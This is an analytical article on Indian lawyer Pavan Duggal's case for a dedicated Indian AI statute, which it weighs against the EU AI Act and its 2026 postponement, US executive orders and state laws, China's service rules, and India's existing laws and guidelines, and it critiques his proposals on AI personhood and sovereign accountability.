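# Pavan Duggal on the EU AI Act and AI regulation around the world

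## Pavan Duggal and the AI laws he compares

Pavan Duggal is an Indian lawyer who writes on technology law and argues that India needs its own AI statute. He cites the AI laws of the European Union, the United States, China and other countries to support his case. The EU has one binding act for the whole field, although its heaviest duties start only in December 2027. The United States has presidential orders and state laws but no general federal statute. China has binding rules for particular kinds of online service. India applies older laws on computers and personal data, along with voluntary guidelines.

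Duggal has practised at the Supreme Court of India since 1988 and has run a technology law firm in New Delhi, Pavan Duggal Associates, since 1998, according to his LinkedIn profile, *Dr. Pavan Duggal*. His first book on AI law was *Artificial Intelligence & Cyber Security Law* (2018), and a later one, *Artificial Intelligence Agents and Law* (2024), covers software that acts with little human direction. His instructor page on the course platform Udemy, *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, credits him with 203 books on all subjects. That figure may count editions separately, because a list of his books on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, numbers the paperback of *Cyber Security Law* as its own entry. He heads the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub, the Global AI Law and Governance Institute, the International Commission on Cyber Security Law and the online Cyberlaw University,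 and in May 2026 he founded the International AI Accountability Forum (IAAF). He calls himself "Architect, Global AI Accountability", and his Outlook India author page, *Pavan Duggal*, repeats the title. The Udemy page also calls him the world's foremost authority on AI law and cites ChatGPT, Grok and other chatbots as independent validation. NDTV's *Pavan Duggal* page describes him as a "Senior Advocate", a rank that Indian courts confer, but his LinkedIn profile uses only "Advocate".

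### The European Union

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets most of its duties according to what an AI system is for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. Social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it, is one.
- **High risk.** Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example. Its provider must assess risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible.
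- **Transparency risk.** A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no rules for spam filters, or for the great majority of systems now in use.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which many different products run. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Providers of the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

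The highest fine, for a banned practice, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, also lists the lower fines: up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems and transparency, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information to the authorities. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for a breach of the high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum in each case is the lower of the two amounts.

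Article 2 determines whom the Act binds, and three of its rules matter most for a company outside Europe. The Act covers any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. It covers deployers, meaning organisations that use AI in their work, if they are in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if their system's output is used in the EU. A firm in Bengaluru that ranks applicants for an employer in Berlin falls under the Act. A Paris developer that sells a system only in India, for use on people there, generally does not, because the system is not sold or deployed in the EU and its output is not used there. Article 2 also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research.

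The dates have changed since the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The main rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the EU postponed those rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The timetable is now this:

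| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duties on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
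| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

In December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for new general-purpose models are in force, but the high-risk rules are not. A high-risk system already on the market when those rules begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

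The Omnibus also weakened some duties and strengthened enforcement. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, gained sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, make companies' commitments binding, and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. A new annex mentions agentic AI, one of Duggal's main subjects, but only as a category of "emerging" technology in the codes that define which systems an outside assessor may certify.

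### The United States

Presidents have set federal AI policy largely through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used a defence production law to make developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan. In July 2025 he signed three more orders, on ideological bias in the models that federal agencies buy, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI technology.

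*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), issued in December 2025, is the executive order that matters most for state law. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers onerous. States with laws on that list risk losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, but leave states their laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

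States had meanwhile passed a great many laws. In 2025 alone 38 of them adopted about 100 AI measures, by a count of the National Conference of State Legislatures that ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reports. Most are narrow, and four show the range:

- **Colorado**, in its 2024 act (Senate Bill 24-205), came closest to the European design. As first passed, it required developers and users of AI that helps decide on jobs, loans, housing or medical care to take reasonable care against discrimination. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Trump's December order criticised it specifically.
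- **California's** Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, deals with the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.
- **New York's** RAISE Act makes similar demands from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Texas**, in House Bill 149, prohibits AI systems that someone builds or uses with the intent to encourage self-harm, commit crimes or discriminate unlawfully. It has applied since January 2026.

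Congress has legislated on particular harms. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has not passed a general AI statute as of December 2026, though members have introduced dozens of bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The hardest question is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group objected that the draft did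 too little about advanced AI.

A Senate draft went further in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress passed the blocking power, the United States would have more control over the release of new models than it has under its present rules. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both houses from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to outlast that change but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

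### China

China regulates AI by type of service. Its main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued the central rules jointly with other ministries. These rules bind companies directly.

The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since 1 March 2022, apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to provide online services in mainland China. They cover personalised feeds, rankings, search results and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. A provider must tell users that it uses an algorithm and let them switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. It may not use their habits to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. Platforms that direct workers must protect their pay and rest. A service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of its algorithm with the regulator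 within ten working days of launch.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer text, images, audio or video from generative AI to the public in mainland China, and they exempt research and internal use. Training data must come from lawful sources, and where it includes personal information the provider needs consent or another legal ground. Providers must prevent discrimination, uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites the overthrow of the state, so the rules combine consumer protection with political control. When a provider finds illegal output, it must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. If a foreign service offered to people in the mainland breaks the rules,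 the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

Since 1 September 2025, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required a visible or audible notice on AI-generated content that could mislead the public. They also require a label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Social media platforms must check uploads for the metadata label and mark posts as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

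### India

India has no AI statute. The Information Technology Act 2000, its general law on electronic transactions and computer offences, does not mention AI, but several of its provisions still apply. Sections 66C and 66D punish identity theft and cheating by impersonation through a computer, which can cover fraud carried out with a cloned voice. Section 11 treats electronic messages that a system sends automatically on a person's behalf as that person's own, which gives courts a starting point for contracts made by software. Section 75 extends the Act to offences committed abroad if they involve a computer in India.

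Section 79 fits less well. It protects "intermediaries", such as social networks and search engines, from liability for what other people post if, among other conditions, they do not select or modify the information. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its operator may not qualify for this protection.

The government has used rules under this Act to deal with deepfakes. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that amendments of February 2026 define synthetic content and give platforms three hours to remove it once a court or competent authority flags it. The definition excludes routine editing and good-faith educational work.

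The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 governs the personal data that AI systems take in. A company needs consent or one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses" to process such data, and must keep it secure or face a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The Act also covers processing abroad if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India. It does not cover personal data that people have themselves made public, which is a large part of what developers collect from the internet. It also does not give anyone a right to refuse or contest a decision made by a machine, although a company that uses personal data for a decision about someone must ensure that the data are complete and accurate. Under the implementing rules of November 2025, the main duties begin in May 2027.

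The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in the same month. The guidelines are non-binding and set out seven principles, including accountability, fairness and "innovation over restraint". They concluded that existing laws could handle most of the risks then known and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. They recommended targeted amendments to fill gaps in those laws, such as the unclear position of AI systems under the intermediary rules. They also proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and a national database of AI incidents.

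The ministry's position has since changed. On 3 July 2026 its most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer. He said officials could prepare a draft but gave no date for a bill. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that India should borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's difficulties with it, and hold the state to the same standard as business.

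## Foreign AI laws as evidence that India needs its own, to February 2026

By November 2023 Duggal was asking for an Indian AI law, more than two years before the IT Secretary said the time for one had probably come. At first he based his case on gaps in India's own statutes and said little about foreign ones. By February 2026 he was naming six jurisdictions that he thought had moved ahead of India.

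### Comments as the foreign rules appeared

In *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated set of slides made after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Duggal said only that the EU was "mulling legislation" on the risks of AI. He did not assess the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021. He was more specific about a New York City law that requires "bias audits" of hiring software, but he placed the duty on the software's suppliers, when it falls on the employers and agencies that use it. He listed 24 countries with AI policies or strategies, including India, and said that no international AI law existed. He also told auditors that there were no AI-specific regulations, although China's rules on recommendation algorithms had applied since March 2022.

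He gave a fuller view in an interview with the news agency IANS, published in Lokmat Times as *Absence of dedicated legal framework a challenge for AI regulations* (2023). He said India was "currently lagging" because it had not decided how to regulate AI, and that many other countries were just as undecided. He wanted India to learn from foreign experience and then write its own "customised approach", with punishments for misuse, defined duties for everyone in the AI business, and rules on intellectual property. The reporter mentions China's generative AI measures, the EU's draft Act and the New York law, but Duggal names no foreign law in his quoted remarks. Nor does he mention the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed less than four weeks earlier. His main articles of 2026 discuss American state laws but not presidential orders.

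In the same interview, he conceded that the Information Technology Act 2000, though "completely silent" on AI, deals with computers, networks and electronic data, so AI "can be broadly brought within its ambit". The government's guidelines took much the same position two years later.

Duggal had good reason to call India undecided. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. But around the same time, the IT ministry published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

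### His reply to the November 2025 guidelines

The India AI Governance Guidelines left AI to existing law for the time being. *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW, quotes Duggal's response: "These are only guidelines, which do not have the force of law." He said nobody would face legal consequences for ignoring them, and called for a dedicated statute on liability, accountability and transparency that would also give AI "conditional personality rights".

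He was right about the guidelines themselves, but companies that ignore them can still break the laws they rely on. A developer that leaves personal data unprotected will risk a penalty under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act once the Act's main duties take effect. His objection is strongest where no statute covers the conduct. For example, a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software has no general right in India to learn how it ranked her, and a voluntary principle of accountability does not give her one.

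Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told DW that the guidelines did not explain how India would reach its aims, such as better access to public data, and that they ignored job losses, psychological and environmental harm, and market concentration. Making the same text legally binding would address Duggal's objection but not hers.

### Legal personality for AI

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In India, a Hindu deity is also a legal person, and a human representative manages its property and goes to court on its behalf. "Conditional" personality would presumably give an AI system some of these capacities if it met certain requirements, but Duggal did not tell DW what the requirements or the rights would be.

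*India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026), which Duggal wrote for Outlook India during New Delhi's AI summit in February, makes his purpose clearer. He describes personhood as the question of whether AI systems can bear "rights, obligations, or liability", and calls it central to accountability. He worries that a system could cause harm by itself and nobody could show that its developer, deployer or user was responsible. The victim would then have nobody to sue, but could sue the system if it were a legal person.

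That would help only if the system had money. A company has assets to pay damages with, but an AI system has none unless the law makes someone give it a fund or buy it insurance. A legislature that can require insurance can require it of the developer directly, so legal personality adds little for the victim. It could even make things worse, if a developer could point to its own product as the responsible party.

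Duggal is asking India to do something new here, and foreign practice counts against his proposal. None of the foreign models he cites gives AI legal personality. The EU AI Act places its duties on providers, deployers and other businesses, and China's rules bind the companies that offer a service. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality. Utah barred its public bodies in 2024 from recognising AI as a legal person. The Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates wrote in 2018 that no law then in force treated AI as a legal person.

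### The argument of February 2026

Most of the Outlook India article is about more ordinary gaps. Duggal begins with the Information Technology Act, a 26-year-old text from which judges have to decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes and whether an AI company counts as an intermediary. He expects different courts to give different answers. In a report on AI liability the same month, the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) supported part of this, finding that Indian liability law was not written for systems that make opaque decisions, change as they learn, and are built by several companies together. For example, the Consumer Protection Act 2019 makes manufacturers liable for defective products but defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which fits software badly.

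Some of the other gaps he identifies in Indian law are smaller than he claims. He calls the legal status of AI agents "entirely undefined", although section 11 of the Information Technology Act already attributes automated messages to the person on whose behalf a system sends them. He also writes that India has no law on AI security, and that its only binding security standard is a set of 2011 rules that point companies to ISO 27001. He is right that this general standard for protecting information is a poor fit, because it does not cover poisoned training data or attacks designed to make a model give wrong outputs. But since 2022 India's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report security incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. This duty is binding, and failure to comply is an offence, but India has no detailed standard for preventing such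 attacks.

Duggal's case against voluntary rules starts with the expense of audits, security and transparency. If these are optional, he argues, careful companies will pay for them, while careless ones will save the money and face no penalty, leaving a "compliance gap that falls precisely where the risks are highest". This is the best argument in the article because it does not depend on anyone's bad faith. It is weaker where customers demand the safeguards. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can insist on an audit in the contract because it has its own regulator to satisfy, whereas a teenager who downloads a companion app cannot. Duggal adds that voluntary codes are even less effective in India because businesses there habitually improvise around rules. He gives no evidence for that, and the same habit would also weaken a statute that nobody enforced.

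In February 2026, the Indian government amended its rules for online intermediaries to require services to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The changes took effect on 20 February. An earlier draft had required the label to fill at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The final version required a prominent label instead of a fixed size. By July, The Pioneer reported, the government was proposing a label that stays visible throughout a video.

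Duggal called the rules "a genuine step forward" against deepfakes. He thinks they fall short because they cover labels and platforms' diligence but not bias, security or liability. They also leave open whether the maker of a generative model is an intermediary. The law firm CMS agrees that the rules are limited in scope. Its *AI laws and regulation in India* describes them as India's first binding obligations specific to AI, but says they apply only to intermediaries and do not amount to a general AI statute.

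His view of the penalty seems to have shifted. In February he wrote that a service which fails to label loses its statutory immunity. In May he told The Interview World that weak enforcement undermined the rules and that companies had little incentive to obey without "meaningful legal consequences". The statements are compatible, because losing immunity is different from paying a fine. The platform can then be sued or prosecuted over the content, but someone still has to bring the case and prove it under another law. The penalty also has no effect on a company that never qualified for immunity.

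Duggal's last argument is that legal clarity helps innovation because "businesses invest more confidently when liability is clear". This is plausible, but he cites no figures, and he opens the same article by describing an Indian AI industry that, under the present law, has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Clarity is also different from strictness. A short law that said who pays when an AI system causes damage might reassure investors more than a long one whose technical standards were missing.

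### The six jurisdictions

The Outlook India article also compares India with the rest of the world. Six jurisdictions, Duggal writes, "now have dedicated AI-cyber legislation", and each gives businesses a clear signal, courts a framework and the public "an accountability structure that goes beyond voluntary compliance". The term "AI-cyber" does not describe these laws well, because most of them are general AI laws in which cybersecurity is a minor part. They also differ a good deal in force:

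- **European Union.** The AI Act is binding, regulates companies directly and carries fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. When Duggal wrote, its main high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the Commission had already proposed to delay them.
- **China.** The rules on algorithms and generative AI are binding, and they regulate particular services. Fines under the algorithm rules themselves reach only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulator can suspend a service, and the data protection law allows much larger fines.
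- **South Korea.** The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and both promotes and regulates AI. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* recommends that India study it alongside the EU Act, and credits it with recognising the needs of small firms.
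- **Japan.** The AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly promotes research and use. It sets up a strategy office under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harm and give advice, but the Act contains no fines.
- **Hungary.** Its 2025 law implements the EU AI Act. It names the national authorities and lets them impose fines, but the duties they enforce come from the EU, so Hungary does not add a separate model to the list.
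- **El Salvador.** By its title, the 2025 law is for the promotion of AI. It created a national AI agency, and its chief aim is to attract developers and research. It has nothing like the EU's list of duties for high-risk systems.

Of the six, the EU, China and South Korea have separate regimes that impose substantial duties on companies and penalise breaches. Duggal's description is wrong for Japan, whose law relies on voluntary compliance, much as India's guidelines do. He also applies his standard for inclusion unevenly. If China's rules for particular services count as dedicated AI legislation, so should India's labelling rules, though they cover much less.

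On the other hand, he left out laws that would have helped his case. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, Vietnam's parliament passed one in December 2025, and Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026. Vietnam and Kazakhstan matter more to his case than Hungary does, because they show that countries without Europe's wealth are also passing AI laws.

India is therefore behind the EU, China and South Korea in binding duties on AI companies, especially duties that cover decisions about people. It is not clearly behind Japan, or the United States at federal level. "The rest of the world" is also not moving in one direction. Begum's *From US–EU Divergence To Global Approach In AI Governance* (2026) describes the EU and the United States as having made strikingly different choices. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), from the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank,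 says only that the EU Act has the potential to become a template for other states.

### Mohanty's defence of the guidelines

Amlan Mohanty, a lead author of the guidelines, sees the lack of a statute as deliberate. He told DW that the EU imposes strict obligations by class of risk, whereas India favours self-regulation and voluntary measures, which give developers "more freedom to innovate while managing AI risks responsibly". Two company founders supported him in the same article. Paul Emmanuel, who runs a data analytics firm, compared the present to the dial-up era of the internet and thought it too early for roadblocks. Yash Shah, of the software company Momentum91, said that a financial start-up in Bengaluru could launch an AI model for assessing loans faster under India's safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification.

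Shah's example is weaker than it looks, because a start-up in Berlin did not have to follow the EU's high-risk rules in November 2025 either. Those rules, which cover credit scoring, had not yet begun to apply. The article also reports a Boston Consulting Group finding that 92% of Indian employees in customer service, operations and production use AI at work, against 72% worldwide. This makes it hard to argue that the lack of a statute has held back adoption, but it does not measure whether the systems treat people fairly, which is Duggal's concern.

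Mohanty's argument for a voluntary code is stronger for uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Such a code can change in weeks as the technology changes, and a small firm with a harmless product avoids paperwork. Duggal's argument for a law is more convincing where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or medical treatment, because the person harmed did not choose the system and cannot make its owner follow a voluntary code. A law limited to such uses would address most of Mohanty's concern about innovation. Pattanaik makes the related point that the content of an Indian law matters more than whether one passes.

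The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to December 2027 weakens both men's use of Europe as evidence. It helps Mohanty in one respect, because the EU could not keep the deadlines set in a detailed statute, which is the sort of rigidity he warned about. It damages Duggal's claim that the EU Act gives business a clear signal, since companies that had prepared for August 2026 had to revise their plans. But the EU kept the duties, and the delay means nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules cost innovators or how many people they protect. Bartoletti (2026), in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, advises companies to use the extra time to build governance that will outlast changing deadlines.

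India's government has moved towards Duggal's view that the country needs its own AI law. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for a new AI law on 11 June 2026 because the world of AI is "very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. As recently as December 2025, according to the column, the government had preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible. Vaishnaw cited the age of the Act, as Duggal had since 2023, rather than any foreign law.

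## The claim that foreign laws leave developing countries unprotected, July 2025 to May 2026

While citing foreign laws as examples for India to follow, Duggal also argued that they protect people in the countries that passed them and do little for anyone else. He concludes that developing countries should write their own rules, both nationally and together. He began developing this argument at a conference he chaired in New Delhi in July 2025.

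### The Duggal Doctrine

The Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law & Governance met on 24 July 2025. Its organisers were Duggal's law firm and two institutes he heads, according to *Dr. Pavan Duggal Leads Historic Legal Dialogue on AI and Emerging Tech* (2025), an admiring report on the Indian technology news site Digital Terminal. The law ministry's legislative department supported the event, but its secretary, Rajiv Mani, spoke there for self-regulation and "minimal enabling regulation". At the 2026 summit, Mani stressed the urgent need for binding law, according to Digital Terminal's *GSAIET 2026 Brings Together Global Leaders to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

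Duggal used his 2025 keynote to present ten principles that any country could build into an AI law. His Udemy profile explains this "Duggal Doctrine" as follows:

1. **Algorithmic accountability:** developers and deployers answer for their systems, data and results.
2. **Liability attribution:** the law states who is responsible for harm.
3. **Accountability by design:** developers build in audit and explanation features from the start.
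4. **Human-centric governance:** human dignity and autonomy are non-negotiable.
5. **AGI preparedness:** governments make rules for artificial general intelligence before it arrives.
6. **Cross-border accountability:** countries agree on how to handle systems that operate in several of them.
7. **Transparency and explainability:** people can understand decisions that affect them.
8. **Digital sovereignty:** each country regulates the AI deployed on its territory.
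9. **Future-proof regulation:** laws set principles, and governments update the details.
10. **Supply-chain accountability:** responsibility extends from developers to deployers and platforms.

Digital sovereignty means that a country's law applies to AI on its territory, whoever made it. Duggal wants India to claim jurisdiction over every AI program available on a computer or phone in the country, and to develop AI of its own. Availability is a very wide test, because a hobbyist in Brazil who put a free model online would come under Indian law even with no Indian customers. The EU AI Act and India's data protection law require a closer connection, such as selling a system in the territory or offering services to people there.

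Cross-border accountability deals with the conflicts such claims create. If India, Nigeria and Germany all regulate the same system, its developer needs to know which rules apply, and each regulator may need the others' help. Duggal proposes common rules on jurisdiction, mutual recognition agreements and international arbitration.

The summit ended with the New Delhi Accord, which endorses the doctrine and recommends a Global AI Governance Council based in New Delhi. Cyberlaw Books' *GSAIET 2025*, which carries the organisers' account, mentions an "international consensus document", but the Accord collects speakers' recommendations and binds no government. According to the Udemy profile, the law ministry backed the Accord and the organisers circulated it to the UN and two Asian regional bodies. Digital Terminal reports only that the ministry supported the summit.

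Participants in the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity, another conference that Duggal directs, went further in November. Its *Outcome Document* (2025) formally appreciates Duggal in its first recommendation and asks the UN and other bodies to create cross-border tribunals, an international AI ombudsperson and arbitration for AI disputes.

### Algorithmic colonialism

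Shortly before founding the IAAF, Duggal published *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (2026), which defines algorithmic colonialism as "the export of governance-free AI into developing markets". He argues that companies deploy systems that make important decisions in countries whose regulators are less able to examine them. He adds that the designers never considered those countries' constitutions, and that people there become sources of data instead of holders of rights.

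Duggal writes that the EU Act protects Europeans, American state laws protect Americans, and China's rules operate within its own constitutional order. The OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Declaration of 2024 set norms, but nobody can enforce them against private companies that work across borders. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 is an agreement between states. In his view, it does not help residents of Lagos, Manila, Dhaka or Delhi if an imported system wrongly denies them credit, matches them to a crime or misclassifies them as a patient.

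Duggal is right that the four non-binding texts give that person no remedy. In *The AI Race*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Uribe Terán (2025) writes that UNESCO's text depends on "normative influence rather than legal enforcement". But the same text counts against Duggal's explanation. All 193 UNESCO members, most of them developing countries, adopted it in 2021. Those developing countries had a full vote, yet no victim can enforce the text, so a greater role for the Global South would not be enough by itself.

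His verdict on the Council of Europe convention is too harsh. The convention requires member states to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Countries outside Europe can join, and people harmed there could then rely on those remedies. But the convention leaves governments considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and it has no effect in countries that stay out.

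Duggal's answer is Sovereign AI Accountability. He writes that every state has the power to regulate AI deployed within its borders, wherever the developer or deployer is based, and bears a "corresponding sovereign responsibility" to do so. The idea adds this responsibility to digital sovereignty. Under it, a government that leaves imported AI unregulated is partly to blame for the results, a criticism that applies to India's government as much as to any foreign company. He says he first proposed the idea at the July 2025 summit, whereas the Udemy profile traces its draft principles to a Global South meeting he chaired on 30 September. The profile also pairs national autonomy with minimum global standards, which his definition in the article leaves out.

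### A loan refused in Delhi

To illustrate the problem, Duggal describes a model trained by one country's developers, hosted in a second country, and sold by a company in a third. He says any remedy for a citizen of a fourth country who is affected by the model is "theoretical".

Suppose a lender in Delhi rejects a woman's application because a scoring model rates her a bad risk. The developer trained the model in Colorado, it runs on servers in China, and a German company sells it. The combination is unlikely, but it involves all the legal systems Duggal names.

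**The EU AI Act** gives her no rights. From December 2027, people affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its decision, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains that without reasons, people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken refusal. But the European Commission's *Article 86* states that the request goes to the deployer, which here is an Indian lender outside the Act's scope. The Act's text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, also covers affected people only if they are "located in the Union", whatever their nationality. The woman may still benefit indirectly, because if the German company sells the same model in Europe, it will have to test and document it to EU standards.

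Duggal does not mention the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which could help her more. It covers companies established in the EU even when they process the data of people who live elsewhere. She may be able to ask the German company for an explanation if it decides for itself how to score people, as a credit bureau does. If it only runs software on the lender's instructions, she has to ask the lender. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

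Colorado's AI act, as first passed, would not protect people in developing countries, because it defined consumers as Colorado residents. US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but its rules generally don't cover lending outside the country.

**China's rules** on recommendation algorithms and generative AI cover services in mainland China, so they do not apply to her loan. China's 2021 data protection law might, because it covers processing that takes place in China, where the servers are. It entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them, so she may have a legal claim. But she would have to pursue it before a Chinese regulator or court, over a loan from an Indian lender. Few people would try, so Duggal's word "theoretical" is fair here.

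**Indian law** offers her the most protection, because the lender, which Duggal's example leaves out, is in India. Reserve Bank of India rules require banks to tell rejected applicants the main reasons in writing, and a separate law on credit bureaus lets her see the credit report that the lender used and have mistakes corrected. AK & Partners' *India's AI Governance Regime* (2026) describes sector rules of this kind as India's alternative to a standalone AI act. From May 2027, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act will also make the lender responsible for how the German company handles her data on its behalf.

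She would still have no general right to have a person review the decision, and she would learn little from a letter that said only "low internal score". The data protection act doesn't provide compensation either, because its penalties go to the government. Parliament could fill both gaps without any change in foreign law.

### Jurisdiction and enforcement

Duggal says the current global order assumes AI systems "travel under the regulatory regime" of the developer's home country. This misdescribes the law, because Article 2 of the EU AI Act, section 3 of India's data protection act and China's generative AI rules all apply to companies based abroad.

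The statement also conflicts with his own complaint about foreign laws. If AI systems remained subject to their home country's rules abroad, the woman in Delhi could use the EU Act's protections against a German system, but he complains that she cannot.

Sovereign AI Accountability therefore claims a power that states already have and use, but enforcing it is harder. A software company with no office, staff or money in India can ignore an Indian regulator's fine. The regulator then needs a foreign court's help or has to block the service. Enforcement is easier against a company with a large business in India. In 2022, for example, India's competition authority fined Google about 13 billion rupees over its Android system. Ghana has less leverage, since a company might leave a small market rather than change its product.

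Naidoo, of the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, also sees a gap, writing in *Reclaiming Authority in Algorithmic Governance* that when governments in the Global South use AI for welfare and policing, legal authority moves to offshore algorithms beyond the reach of their courts. Naidoo proposes a "Digital License to Operate" with local audits. Such a licence would let a government refuse permission before anyone is harmed, instead of pursuing a company abroad afterwards.

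In *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, Pathak compares four jurisdictions and finds that the differences between them leave victims "without a functional remedy". This supports Duggal's diagnosis, but Pathak would solve the problem by basing liability on who demonstrably controls a system instead of on territory, without waiting for a global treaty, which Pathak considers utopian.

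### The EU model in developing countries

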